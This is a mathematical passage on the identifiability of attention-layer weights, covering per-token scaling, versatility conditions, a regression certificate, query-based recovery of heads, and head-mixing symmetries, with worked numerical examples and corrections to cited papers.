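(2y₁ + y₂)(y₁ + y₂) = 2y₁² + 3y₁y₂ + y₂².

A one-hot token has either y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 or the reverse. It reveals the coefficient 2 or the coefficient 1, but never the 3, because y₁y₂ is always zero. Now double the first column of C and halve the first row of W. The product becomes

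(4y₁ + y₂)(½y₁ + y₂) = 2y₁² + 4.5y₁y₂ + y₂².

The coefficients of the squared terms are unchanged, so the two layers agree on both one-hot tokens, but not on the token (1, 1), whose effect rises from 6 to 7.5.

A finite vocabulary can be enough to remove this extra freedom. If we add (1, 1) to the vocabulary in this example, the two scales must be equal, leaving only the single λ. The new token's score and value are sums of those of the other two tokens, so it cannot have a scale of its own. A ratio of ½ between the scales would preserve the one product shown above, but it would change the product for the second row of C.

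The n free scales therefore depend on the embedding vectors being linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is impossible when there are more tokens than embedding dimensions, and language models usually have many more. Ustaomeroglu and Qu argue that a smaller embedding only introduces a small approximation gap and leaves the core theory intact. This is reasonable for what the layer can compute, but identifiability can change qualitatively, because moving the weights in directions that previously left the output unchanged now changes it slightly. If the embedding vectors are nearly orthogonal, the loss will still be almost flat in those directions, and training may take a long time to settle the weights along them.

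### How a diagonal score matrix can lose its pattern

Per-token scaling does not yet explain the unrecognisable matrices in the collision experiment. In the clearest case, the designed C was diagonal, and scaling a column of a diagonal matrix leaves it diagonal. With one-hot tokens, a learned C equivalent to that design would still be diagonal, except possibly in the columns of items that have no effect.

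The pattern can disappear when the embedding vectors are orthogonal but not one-hot. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Let C be the identity matrix, and let W have the entries 1 and 0, for a single output. Each token has score 2 with itself, score 0 with the other token, and value 1. Now triple every score for the second token and divide its value by three. The weights that achieve this are

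- C with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2),
- W with entries ⅔ and ⅓.

The second token now has score 6 with itself and value ⅓, so its effect on itself is still 2. The scores between different tokens are still zero, so the function on this vocabulary has not changed. But C is no longer diagonal. Each scale applies to a token, and a token such as (1, −1) is nonzero in both coordinates, so changing its scale changes entries throughout the matrix.

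We can calculate the pair-effect table for any embedding by replacing C(μ, ν) with the score x_μ C x_νᵀ and row ν of W with the value x_ν W. Comparing these quantities removes the difference between one-hot and other embeddings, but each token still has its own scale if the embedding vectors are linearly independent.

A vocabulary with fewer items than the embedding has dimensions provides a much larger source of freedom. For instance, 100 linearly independent tokens in 128 dimensions have 10,000 scores with each other, while C has 16,384 entries. C can therefore change in 6,384 independent directions without changing any score. With one output, W can change in another 28. The 100 per-token scales are in addition to these.

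### Equal sums do not make two layers equivalent

In Corollary 4.9, Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the relation between learned and ground-truth weights by a sum over the vocabulary, so that the two settings must agree on

Σ_ν C(μ, ν) · W(ν, k)

for every item μ and every output k. This condition is weaker than equality of the pair-effect tables. Corollary D.3, in the appendix, instead requires each product C(μ, ν)·W(ν, k) to agree separately.

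A vocabulary of two one-hot tokens is enough to show the difference. Let both tokens have value 1, and let token 1's scores for tokens 1 and 2 be (1, 0) in one layer and (0, 1) in another. The sum for token 1 is 1 in both layers, so both output 1 at token 1 when the sequence contains one copy of each token. But if the sequence consists of two copies of token 1, the output at each copy is 2 in the first layer and 0 in the second.

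The sum is the output at μ when every vocabulary item occurs exactly once. In the three-token example, the sums were 4, −3 and 2, the same as the outputs on the sequence 1, 2, 3. Two layers with equal sums must agree on all such sequences, but they can disagree when an item is missing or repeated.

Corollary 4.9 is therefore true of all equivalent weights, since equal products have equal sums, but it does not work as a test of equivalence. For a vocabulary of 100 items and one output, it involves comparing only 100 numbers, while the table has 10,000. The condition in the appendix is the right one, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu follow it in their plots, which compare the individual products for learned and designed weights. The sum in the main text looks like a slip that does not affect those comparisons. Their preprint has had only one version, from June 2025, and the proceedings page for the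 published paper lists no erratum.

### Softmax frees the rows instead of the columns

A fixed vocabulary also gives softmax attention a freedom that it lacks on arbitrary real tokens. With one-hot tokens, output k of a softmax head at a position that holds μ is

Σ_ν s(ν) e^{C(μ, ν)} W(ν, k) / Σ_ν s(ν) e^{C(μ, ν)}.

If we add a constant r(μ) to every entry in row μ of C, every exponential in that row is multiplied by e^{r(μ)}. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Each row can have its own constant, which gives n free numbers. Morrow credits Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) with a detailed discussion of such symmetries, including the invariance of softmax under certain translations.

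In the first setting of the three-token example, the scores of token 1 are 1, 2 and 0. On the sequence 1, 2, 3, softmax turns them into attention weights of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the output at token 1 is 1.06. Adding 5 to each score gives 6, 7 and 5, which produce the same attention weights and the same output. In linear attention, adding 5 to each score would change the output from 4 to 14.

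Per-token scaling, by contrast, does not preserve the output under softmax. The second setting, which was equivalent to the first in linear attention, gives an output of 0.62 with softmax. Softmax exponentiates the scores before they are multiplied by the values, so a factor in the values can no longer cancel a factor in the scores.

The proof that C is unique for arbitrary real tokens used a zero vector, whose score is always zero, as a reference for the other scores. A one-hot vocabulary has no zero vector. The coordinates of each one-hot vector add up to one, so adding r(μ) to every entry of row μ shifts every score of μ by r(μ). If the vocabulary included the zero vector, for example as an unmasked padding token, its score would stay at zero while the others shifted, and the attention weights would change.

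The function computed by softmax attention determines everything else as long as the items do not all have the same value and sequences can have three tokens. As with real tokens, sequences of identical tokens determine W. Once W is known, the output at μ in the sequence μ, ρ shows how μ divides its attention between the two, provided that their values differ. This determines C(μ, ρ) − C(μ, μ). If another item ν has the same value as μ, we can add it to the sequence and measure how much the attention on ρ falls. The function therefore fixes the differences between the scores within each row.

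When the tokens are one-hot, we can compare scores down a column of a linear attention score matrix to see how strongly different tokens score the same token, but comparisons along a row depend on arbitrary scales. The reverse is true in softmax attention, where differences along a row have meaning but comparisons down a column depend on arbitrary constants.

A narrow head may not be able to use all of the softmax freedom, because adding constants to the rows can raise the rank of C by one, and queries and keys of length a cannot produce a score matrix of rank above a. Per-token scaling in linear attention does not have this limit, because multiplying the columns of a matrix by nonzero numbers does not change its rank.

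## Training data that do not determine the function

The weight changes described so far cause no errors because they leave the function unchanged. However, two settings of the weights can fit every training example exactly and still compute different functions. This is more harmful because at most one of them is correct on all new inputs, and the training loss cannot be used to tell which.

One-token sequences alone do not determine the function, because adding the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) to C does not change the output on them. In the running example, this changes the rows of C from (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (2, 2) and (−1, 1). The original and altered layers both output (2, 0) for the token (1, 0) alone and (24, −16) for the token (1, 2) alone. But when the two tokens appear together, the output at (1, 0) is (14, −8) in the original layer and (20, −12) in the altered one.

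### The versatility condition

With one-hot tokens, the output at a position that holds item μ is the sum of s(ν)·T(μ, ν, k) over all items ν in the vocabulary, where s(ν) is the number of copies of ν in the sequence and T is the pair-effect table. For fixed μ and k, each training sequence that contains μ therefore gives one linear equation in the n unknowns T(μ, ν, k), with the counts s(ν) as coefficients.

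Ustaomeroglu and Qu collect these counts in a matrix S_μ, with one row for each training sequence containing μ and one column for each vocabulary item. Their versatility condition is that S_μ has full column rank for every μ, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Equivalently, S_μ δ = 0 only if δ = 0.

Their generalisation theorem follows in two steps. Suppose the learned and the ground-truth weights both fit the training data exactly, and let δ(ν) be the difference between their table entries for ν's effect on μ. Subtracting the two sets of equations gives S_μ δ = 0, so δ is zero and the tables are equal. Zero training error then implies zero error on new sequences of the same length. Because the table does not depend on sequence length, the result extends to other lengths, provided a single setting of the weights is correct at every length.

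S_μ needs at least n rows to have rank n. In the collision experiment, the vocabulary had 360 positions and the training set had 100,000 sequences of 20 agents. If the positions were independent and uniform, each position appeared in about 5,400 sequences, 15 times the minimum of 360.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu argue that varied data will almost always satisfy the condition. In an appendix they prove that the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of sequences if the covariance matrix of the counts is positive definite. That premise requires every weighted sum of the counts to vary between sequences. It fails in their setting because all sequences have the same length L, so the counts always add up to L. But it is enough to assume the weaker premise that no weighted sum of the counts is zero in every sequence that contains μ. Independent, uniformly drawn tokens satisfy this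 when L is at least two.

### Two functions that fit the same sequences

Data can easily violate the condition if tokens never repeat. The earlier three-token example has one output and a pair-effect table with rows (2, 2, 0), (0, 1, −4) and (4, 0, −2). Suppose its training set consists of the three pairs of different tokens, (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3).

Token 1 occurs in two of these sequences, with counts (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). That gives two equations for three unknown effects. Both equations still hold if we lower token 1's effect on itself by any amount and raise the other two effects on it by the same amount. Lowering it by 2 changes the first row of the table from (2, 2, 0) to (0, 4, 2). If the values of the three tokens are 2, 1 and −1, we can do this by changing only token 1's scores, from (1, 2, 0) to (0, 4, −2).

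| Sequence | In the training set? | Output at token 1, original layer | Output at token 1, altered layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | no | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | no | 4 | 6 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the training set already contains every pair of different tokens. Testing on such pairs would not reveal the problem either, since both layers would have zero error. Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that a model does not need versatility to do well on the distribution it was trained on. But adding the single sequence 1, 2, 3 gives a third independent equation for each token, which determines the whole function.

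The same problem occurs whenever all training sequences have one length L* and contain no repeated token. The count of μ is then always 1, and the other counts add up to L* − 1. Raising μ's effect on itself by a and lowering every other effect on μ by a/(L* − 1) therefore changes nothing at length L*. At length L it changes the output by

a·(L* − L)/(L* − 1),

as Ustaomeroglu and Qu calculate. In the example above, a is −2 and L* is 2.

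In the gene task of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, for example, each allele occurs at most once in a sequence, and some alleles are always active, so their correct output is always 1. The designed weights give an always-active allele a score of 1/L for every allele, with all values equal to 1. If L is 20 in training, the output is 1 on those sequences but 2 on sequences of length 40. If an always-active allele instead has score 1 for itself and 0 for all others, its output is 1 at every length, because it occurs exactly once. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present the task as one where a single linear layer cannot generalise to other lengths, which is true of their weights but not of this second design. The two designs fit data of length 20 equally well, and only sequences of other lengths or with repeated alleles could distinguish them.

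### Rewriting the layer as a linear regression

Counting tokens works only for a fixed vocabulary. For real-valued tokens, *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (Yau et al.) gives a test based on rewriting the layer as a linear regression on cubic features.

Let A = XᵀX, and let x be the token at whose position we read the output. Output k is then the sum of

x(m) · C(m, i) · A(i, j) · W(j, k)

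over all m, i and j. The weights and the input are in separate factors, so we can group the terms by what depends on the input. Since A(i, j) = A(j, i), the distinct features are

A(i, j) · x(m), with i ≤ j.

There are d²(d + 1)/2 of them, and each is a cubic polynomial in the entries of X. The map p from weights to coefficients gives the feature A(i, j)·x(m) the coefficient

p_k(ij, m) = C(m, i)·W(j, k) + C(m, j)·W(i, k)  if i < j,
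p_k(ii, m) = C(m, i)·W(i, k)  if i = j.

(A corollary in the paper counts the case i = j twice, but the proof uses the formula given here.) If H(X) is the list of all features, output k is the dot product p_k · H(X). With several heads, their coefficients add up.

For the first output of the running example, the six features and coefficients are:

| Feature | Coefficient | Feature value at token 1 | Feature value at token 2 |
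|---|---|---|---|
| A(1,1)·x(1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A(1,2)·x(1) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A(2,2)·x(1) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A(1,1)·x(2) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A(1,2)·x(2) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A(2,2)·x(2) | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Multiplying and adding gives 14 at the first token and 26 at the second, as before. The first three coefficients are those of 2y₁² + 3y₁y₂ + y₂², the polynomial for token y's effect on (1, 0). Two layers compute the same function on all real inputs exactly when they have the same coefficients, so p is invariant.

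### The certificate

The training data determine the coefficients if the features are linearly independent on those data. To check this, Yau and colleagues form the second-moment matrix

Λ = average of H(X) H(X)ᵀ over the training inputs

and compute its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. For any coefficient vector q, the number qᵀΛq is the average of (q · H(X))² over the training inputs, and λ_min is its smallest value among vectors q of length one. If λ_min is above zero, no combination of features vanishes on the whole training set.

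Suppose two settings of the weights both have zero training loss. For any output, the difference q between their coefficients satisfies q · H(X) = 0 on every training input, so q must be zero. The two layers therefore agree on all inputs, including longer and shorter sequences. The test does not use the labels or any trained weights, so one can run it before training.

Training data containing only one-token sequences do not determine the function. When x is the only token, A(1,2)·x(1) and A(1,1)·x(2) both equal x(1)²·x(2), so no such dataset can separate their coefficients. Random inputs usually do determine the function. Yau and colleagues prove this for X with independent entries from a common distribution, such as a standard normal, although their statement needs at least two tokens per sequence. The distribution's fourth moment must be larger than the square of its second moment. This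 excludes entries that are always 1 or −1, for which every diagonal entry of A equals the sequence length.

The argument also assumes that some setting of the weights reaches zero loss. Otherwise, more than one function may achieve the lowest loss, because a layer with few heads cannot produce every coefficient vector, and two that it can produce may be equally close to the ideal one. Similarly, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has infinitely many best rank-one approximations. With d² or more heads, the layer can produce every coefficient vector, so the problem becomes ordinary least squares, and a positive λ_min guarantees a unique best function even for noisy data.

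The test takes polynomial time, but that time grows quickly with d. For d = 512 there are about 67 million features, so Λ would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. Λ could have full rank only if the data contained at least 67 million positions with a known output.

### When the fit is only approximate

Training rarely reaches a loss of exactly zero. Suppose two layers f and f′ each have a mean squared error of at most ε on noise-free training data. How far apart can their outputs be on a new input?

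Let q_k be the difference between their coefficients for output k. The bound takes three steps:

- On the training data, the root-mean-square distance of each layer from the labels is at most √ε. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square distance between the layers is at most 2√ε, so their mean squared difference is at most 4ε.
- That mean squared difference equals the sum of q_kᵀ Λ q_k over all outputs, which is at least λ_min · Σ_k ‖q_k‖². Therefore Σ_k ‖q_k‖² ≤ 4ε/λ_min.
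- On a new input X, the difference in output k is q_k · H(X), whose square is at most ‖q_k‖² ‖H(X)‖² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The squared features add up to at most ‖X‖⁶, where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X.

Together these give

‖f(X) − f′(X)‖² ≤ (4ε/λ_min) · ‖X‖⁶,

or, after taking the square root, ‖f(X) − f′(X)‖ ≤ 2·√(ε/λ_min) · ‖X‖³. If one of the layers is the ground truth, its error is zero and the factor 2 disappears.

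The lemma of Yau and colleagues instead has ‖f(X) − f′(X)‖ ≤ (ε/λ_min)·‖X‖⁶, without the square on the left. Their proof starts from the squared difference, so the square seems to have been left out of the statement by mistake. The printed version cannot be right, because dividing every token by ten shrinks the difference in outputs by a factor of a thousand but the right-hand side by a factor of a million. Any two layers whose outputs differ would therefore violate the bound for small enough inputs. The proof also uses ε where two approximate fits require 4ε.

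The correction matters in practice because √ε is much larger than ε when ε is small. Reducing the bound on the difference by a factor of ten requires reducing the training loss by a factor of a hundred. A small but positive λ_min also weakens the guarantee, because some combination of features is then nearly absent from the training data.

### An experiment with Gaussian and perpendicular keys

Yau and colleagues tested the certificate on associative memory, the task of looking up a stored value by its key. Each input contains d keys k₁, …, k_d with values v₁, …, v_d, and a query q that equals one of the keys. A token joins a key and its value into one row (k_j, v_j), and the last token is (q, ζ), where ζ is random noise. In the ground-truth weights, C is the identity on the key half of the token and zero elsewhere, while W is the identity on the value half. The layer thus compares the query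 with every key and adds up the values:

Σ_j (q·k_j) v_j.

(Applied literally, the layer also adds ‖q‖²ζ, because the last token attends to itself. The formula for the label in the paper leaves this term out.)

The experiment used d = 4, so each token had 8 entries and there were 288 features. Each dataset had 2¹⁴ = 16,384 examples. In one dataset, all keys and values were independent Gaussian vectors, and λ_min was 0.06. In the other, the four keys of each example formed a random unitary matrix, as did the four values, so the vectors in each set were perpendicular and had length one. This dataset had a λ_min of 0, even though its keys and values were freshly drawn for every example.

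On each dataset, Yau and colleagues trained models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 heads by stochastic gradient descent, then measured the distance between the learned and ground-truth coefficients. The coefficients coincided on the Gaussian data but were far apart on the unitary data, so the models trained on it computed a different function from the ground truth.

The unitary keys make features coincide. If four perpendicular unit vectors form a matrix, its columns are also perpendicular and of length one. Summed over the four keys, the products k_j(1)·k_j(2) therefore cancel, and the only contribution left in A(1,2) comes from the query token, so A(1,2) = q(1)·q(2). The same holds for every other pair of key coordinates. As a result,

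A(1,2)·q(3) = A(1,3)·q(2) = A(2,3)·q(1) = q(1)·q(2)·q(3)

in every example. The ground truth has coefficient 0 on all three features, but the coefficients 1, −1 and 0 would fit equally well. With Gaussian keys the three features differ, and a model with those coefficients would make mistakes.

A zero eigenvalue alone does not prove that trained models will fail, because a layer with few heads may be unable to produce the alternative coefficients. The experiment shows that the failure does occur in this task, but it measures the distance between coefficients, so the result does not establish how large the errors would be on any particular kind of new input.

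In a second test, Yau and colleagues mixed the two datasets in proportions from 95% to 100% unitary examples and fitted the coefficients by regression. The learned coefficients came closer to the true ones as λ_min rose. With exact arithmetic and noise-free data, any positive λ_min would have been enough for a perfect match. The bound for approximate fits predicts the gradual improvement, since the possible error in the coefficients is proportional to √(ε/λ_min).

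For the Gaussian dataset, the same bound gives a rather weak guarantee. A typical input has ‖X‖² near 40, so for two models that each have a root-mean-square training error of 0.001, the bound only limits their difference to about 2. The bound covers the worst possible direction of error, though, and the coefficients in the experiment matched well.

### Why one-hot tokens always fail the certificate

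With one-hot tokens, A = XᵀX is diagonal, so the feature A(i, j)·x(m) is zero in every sequence when i ≠ j. Λ therefore contains rows of zeros, and λ_min is 0 however much data there is. For a vocabulary of three, 9 of the 18 features are always zero.

Such data can still determine the function on the vocabulary, as the three pairs together with the sequence 1, 2, 3 did above. The certificate is stricter because it requires agreement on all real-valued tokens. If tokens such as (1, 1) can never occur, disagreement on them is harmless, and a failed certificate is not a concern.

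We can adapt the test to the vocabulary by dropping the features that are always zero, because Yau and colleagues prove a general version of their lemma that allows any list of features in which the output is linear. The n² remaining features are A(ν, ν)·x(μ), each of which equals the count s(ν) at positions that hold μ and zero elsewhere. The second-moment matrix of these features splits into one block for each μ. If the training loss covers every position, the block for μ has a positive smallest eigenvalue exactly when S_μ has full column rank. The versatility condition is therefore the same test with a shorter list of features.

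Other finite vocabularies can pass the full test, but only if they have at least d(d + 1)/2 different tokens. This is because A is a sum of the matrices x_νᵀx_ν, one for each token in the sequence, and these must span all symmetric d × d matrices. The minimum is three tokens for d = 2, which the vocabulary (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) reaches, and 131,328 for d = 512.

This limits how the certificate applies to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Yau and colleagues construct a linear attention layer that simulates these machines up to a given size and number of steps. They prove that if a training set of such computations passes the certificate, the learned layer will simulate every machine within those limits. But their construction represents letters and positions by perpendicular unit vectors. As with one-hot tokens, the products of different position coordinates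 are then always zero, so no training set in this encoding can pass the full test. A guarantee for these inputs would need a reduced list of features.

### Learning a head from chosen inputs

A learner who can choose a model's inputs and see its outputs, instead of relying on a fixed training set, can pick inputs that reveal the weights. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, do this for a single softmax head with one output, read at the last token. The head's weights are a score matrix C and a value vector w. If w is not zero, d + d² inputs are enough to recover both exactly.

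The first d inputs are single tokens. A lone token has attention weight 1, so the output for the input e_j, which has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, is w_j.

Each of the other inputs has two tokens, e_j + u followed by e_j, where u is a vector that the learner picks. The difference between their scores is e_j C uᵀ. With two tokens, softmax turns this difference into the attention weight α = 1/(1 + exp(−e_j C uᵀ)) on the first token, and the output is

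y = w_j + α·(u·w).

Only α is unknown here, so the learner can solve for it and then compute e_j C uᵀ = log(α/(1 − α)). If w_ℓ is nonzero, choosing u = e_ℓ gives the entry C(j, ℓ) directly. If w_ℓ is zero, the learner adds to u a coordinate with a nonzero value, then subtracts that coordinate's entry of C.

Take C from the running example and w = (1, 1). To find C(1, 2), we send the tokens (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their scores are 3 and 2, so α is about 0.731 and the output is 1.731. Subtracting w₁ = 1 leaves 0.731, and log(0.731/0.269) is 1, which is the correct value of C(1, 2).

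For d = 512, the method needs 262,656 inputs. When queries and keys have length r smaller than d, C has rank at most r, and the number of two-token inputs falls from d² to the order of rd. The learner then replaces e_j and u with random Gaussian vectors, so each input gives one random linear measurement of C. Among the matrices that match all the measurements, a convex optimisation finds the one with the smallest sum of singular values. With r = 64, C has 61,440 degrees of freedom instead of 262,144, so the number of two-token inputs could fall by at most about a factor of four.

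This method can still work when a feedforward layer follows the head. Suppose the layer has no bias terms and uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Reversing the sign of every token leaves all scores unchanged and reverses the sign of the head's output. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the model's output for −X from its output for X removes the nonlinearity. Bhattamishra and colleagues can therefore recover C using twice as many inputs, unless the combined value vector is zero.

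Rounded or noisy outputs make the task harder, since log(α/(1 − α)) changes very steeply when α is near 0 or 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues scale the inputs to keep the score difference between −½ and ½, which requires a known upper bound B on the size of C and a lower bound on the nonzero entries of w. The number of inputs is still of order d², but the outputs must be very precise. If B = 10, d = 512, every nonzero entry of w is at least 0.01 and an error of 0.1 in C is allowed, the constants in their proof require outputs accurate to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. They also show that, under stronger assumptions, a learner who sees only whether each output is positive can approximate C and the direction of w. The length of w cannot be recovered in this case, because it does not affect the sign of any output.

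Chosen inputs can determine a linear head's function but not its free scale λ. Softmax heads are also not unique when several in a layer have the same score matrix, because they can exchange parts of their values without changing the layer's output. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) therefore merges such heads before comparing models. According to *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026), a layer that makes all tokens equal leaves the scores of later layers unobservable.

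## Several heads and several layers

Most transformers run several heads in parallel in each layer and stack many layers. In linear attention, both add more ways to change the weights without changing the function.

### Linear heads can be mixed

A layer with H heads adds up their outputs:

Σ_h (X C_h Xᵀ) X W_h.

The weights enter this sum only in products C_h(m, i)·W_h(j, k), and heads whose products have the same indices multiply the same numbers from the input. The function therefore depends on the heads only through the matrix

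U = Σ_h vec(C_h) vec(W_h)ᵀ,

as *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* shows. Here vec lists the entries of a matrix in one long column.

Let P have columns vec(C_h) and R have columns vec(W_h), so that U = P Rᵀ. This has the same form as C = W_Q W_Kᵀ, so we can again insert an invertible matrix and its inverse. For any invertible H × H matrix G, replacing P with PG and R with R(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves U unchanged. Each new score matrix is a weighted sum of all the old ones. With one head, G is the single scale λ.

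For example, two heads can change as follows:

- C₁ → C₁ + C₂, with W₁ unchanged,
- W₂ → W₂ − W₁, with C₂ unchanged.

Let head 1 be the running example, with C₁ = (2, 1), (0, 1) and W₁ = (1, 0), (1, −1), listed by rows. Let head 2 have the identity as C₂ and the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) as W₂. For the tokens (1, 0) and (1, 2), the outputs at the first position are:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Whole layer |
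|---|---|---|---|
| Original heads | (14, −8) | (2, 2) | (16, −6) |
| Mixed heads | (18, −10) | (−2, 4) | (16, −6) |

The two intact layers agree on every input, but deleting head 2 leaves (14, −8) in one and (18, −10) in the other. What head 3 does therefore depends on the particular weights and cannot be determined from the function alone.

### When a rank limit restricts the mixing

The argument above lets every C_h be any d × d matrix. In practice, the rank of C_h is at most the head's inner width a, which is often d/H. A sum of two such score matrices usually has rank 2a, which is too high for a single head.

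If the columns of all the query matrices in a layer are linearly independent, and so are those of all the key matrices, then a weighted sum of r score matrices with nonzero weights has rank ra, where a is the head width. Each new head has rank at most a, so it can use only one old head. Mixing therefore reduces to reordering the heads and choosing one scale for each. With eight heads of width 64 and d = 512, this leaves 8 free dimensions instead of the 64 in a full 8 × 8 matrix G.

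This limit may not apply to heads that share weights. In grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory, several heads share one key matrix and one value projection but have their own query and output matrices. Sums of their score matrices and sums of their value matrices still have rank at most a. In a linear layer of this kind, any invertible G can mix the heads within a group.

Henry and colleagues mention reordering the heads as the new symmetry that comes with having several of them. Reordering accounts for nearly all the effect of mixing when the heads are narrow and share no weights, but only a small part of it when they have full score matrices.

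### Two heads that cancel

Swapping the key and value directions of a rank-one head leaves its output unchanged. If we also reverse the sign of the swapped copy, the two heads cancel:

- head 1: C₁ = q kᵀ, W₁ = v hᵀ,
- head 2: C₂ = q vᵀ, W₂ = −k hᵀ.

With q = k = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and a single output, head 1 outputs 2 at both tokens of the running example and head 2 outputs −2. Their outputs sum to zero on this and every other input. We could therefore add this pair to any linear layer with room for two more heads, and multiply both value matrices by a million, without changing the layer's function. This means a large output from one head doesn't prove that the head matters.

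Adding the pair changes U unless k and v are parallel, so the function does not determine U, although U determines the function. The function determines only the coefficients of the cubic features, summed over the heads. For d = d′ = 2, U has 16 entries, but there are only 12 coefficients. Three heads with full matrices have 24 weights, and mixing accounts for 9 dimensions of redundancy. The other 15 dimensions exceed the 12 coefficients, so at least three more are redundant. With d = d′ = 512, this count guarantees redundancy beyond mixing for typical weights only above about 77,000 heads.

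The function does not determine even the number of heads. The learning algorithm in *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* fits U by regression and then splits it into heads by a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. The regression has many exact solutions because the features A(i, j)·x(m) and A(j, i)·x(m) are equal. Standard solvers return the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. For data from the single head of the running example, that solution has rank four, so the algorithm would return four heads that together compute the same function as the original head.

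### Softmax keeps different heads apart

Under softmax, each head exponentiates and normalises its own scores before the layer adds the outputs, so a head with score matrix C₁ + C₂ cannot compute part of another head's output. If two heads have the same score matrix, their attention weights are identical, so part of one head's values can still be moved to the other without changing the layer's output.

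Bhattamishra and colleagues use this to prove that the weights of a multi-head softmax layer are not unique in general. In their example, all heads share one score matrix, and head h has the value vector λ_h b, where the λ_h are non-negative and add up to one. Every such choice of the λ_h gives the same function. The example is special because randomly drawn heads almost never share a score matrix.

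*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* shows that, for a layer with one output read at the last token, nothing else can go wrong apart from the order of the heads. It defines a canonical form in two steps:

1. Merge all heads that have the same score matrix and add up their value vectors.
2. Drop every merged head whose value vector is zero.

Three heads with score matrices A, A and B and value vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) reduce to two heads, A with value vector (3, 1) and B with (0, 1). If the second value vector were (−1, 0), the first two heads would cancel, leaving only B. Two layers agree on all three-token inputs exactly when they have the same canonical form, and in that case they agree on inputs of every length.

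The proof rests on the fact that heads with distinct score matrices are linearly independent. Take the tokens z + tu, z and z, where t is a number and the last z is the query. A head with score matrix C and value vector v outputs

z·v + t(u·v) · e^(ts)/(e^(ts) + 2), where s = z C uᵀ.

For typical z and u, distinct score matrices give distinct values of s. For complex t, the fraction becomes infinite wherever e^(ts) = −2, and these points are different for each nonzero s. No other head can cancel the infinity, so if a sum of such heads is zero, u·v must be zero for every head with s ≠ 0. If there is also a head with s = 0, its fraction is constant and it is the only term left in the sum, so its u·v must be zero too. Since this holds for typical u, every v must be zero.

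Two-token inputs would not be enough. For example, three heads with score matrices C, −C and 0 and value vectors v, v and −2v cancel exactly on a two-token input. Their attention weights on the token other than the query are p, 1 − p and ½, and p + (1 − p) − 2·½ = 0. Adding a second copy of the query token can break the cancellation. The three weights on the remaining token might then be 0.5, 0.2 and ⅓, and 0.5 + 0.2 − ⅔ is not zero.

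These results assume that tokens can be any real vectors. With one-hot tokens, adding a constant to every entry in a row of C does not change softmax attention. So if two heads' score matrices differ only by such constants, adding a matrix to one head's value matrix and subtracting it from the other's also leaves their combined output unchanged.

A related theorem covers layers whose full output vector is visible at every token. Tran and colleagues restate it from *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*. It requires all query, key, value and output matrices to have rank a, and all score matrices within a layer to differ. Two layers that compute the same function then have the same number of heads, and can differ only in the order of the heads and in the two invertible matrices inside each head. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists the same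 changes. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a neuron in an ordinary network. Both can be reordered within their layer, but a head's output can undergo any invertible transformation that the next matrix reverses, while a neuron can only be rescaled.

Unique weights can still be hard to find. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* gives a procedure that recovers all H canonical heads with probability one from 4Hd² − 2H + 1 chosen inputs. This requires knowing H and having exact outputs and calculations. The procedure repeats the query token m times and changes one other token. The output is then a sum of H simple fractions in m, one for each head, and interpolation separates them. The procedure found every head in every test when outputs were accurate to 180 digits. When outputs were rounded to double precision, it succeeded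 in 99 of 100 runs for two heads in three dimensions, but in one of 100 for four heads and none for eight.

### Three freedoms in a stack of linear layers

In a stack with one head per layer, layer i has the matrices C_i and W_i and works on the output of layer i − 1. The coordinates in which one layer passes its output to the next are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix B, we can make the replacements

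W_i → W_i B,  C_{i+1} → B⁻¹ C_{i+1} (B⁻¹)ᵀ,  W_{i+1} → B⁻¹ W_{i+1}.

This multiplies every vector between the two layers by B, and the next layer undoes the change.

In the running example, the first layer outputs (14, −8) and (26, −16). If the second layer's score matrix is the identity, the first token's score with itself is 14² + 8² = 260. Let B have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The vectors between the layers become (14, 6) and (26, 10), and the new score matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The score is still 260, but the first token's second coordinate has changed from −8 to 6, so we can't infer anything about the function from the sign of an intermediate coordinate.

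Henry and colleagues remove this freedom by expressing every score matrix in the coordinates of the network's input. With l layers, let

M₁ = C₁,  M_i = (W₁⋯W_{i−1}) C_i (W₁⋯W_{i−1})ᵀ,  L = W₁⋯W_l.

The M_i are effective score matrices and L is the combined value map. The function depends only on them. For two layers, the output at token x is

x M₁ A M₂ A M₁ᵀ A M₁ A L, with A = XᵀX.

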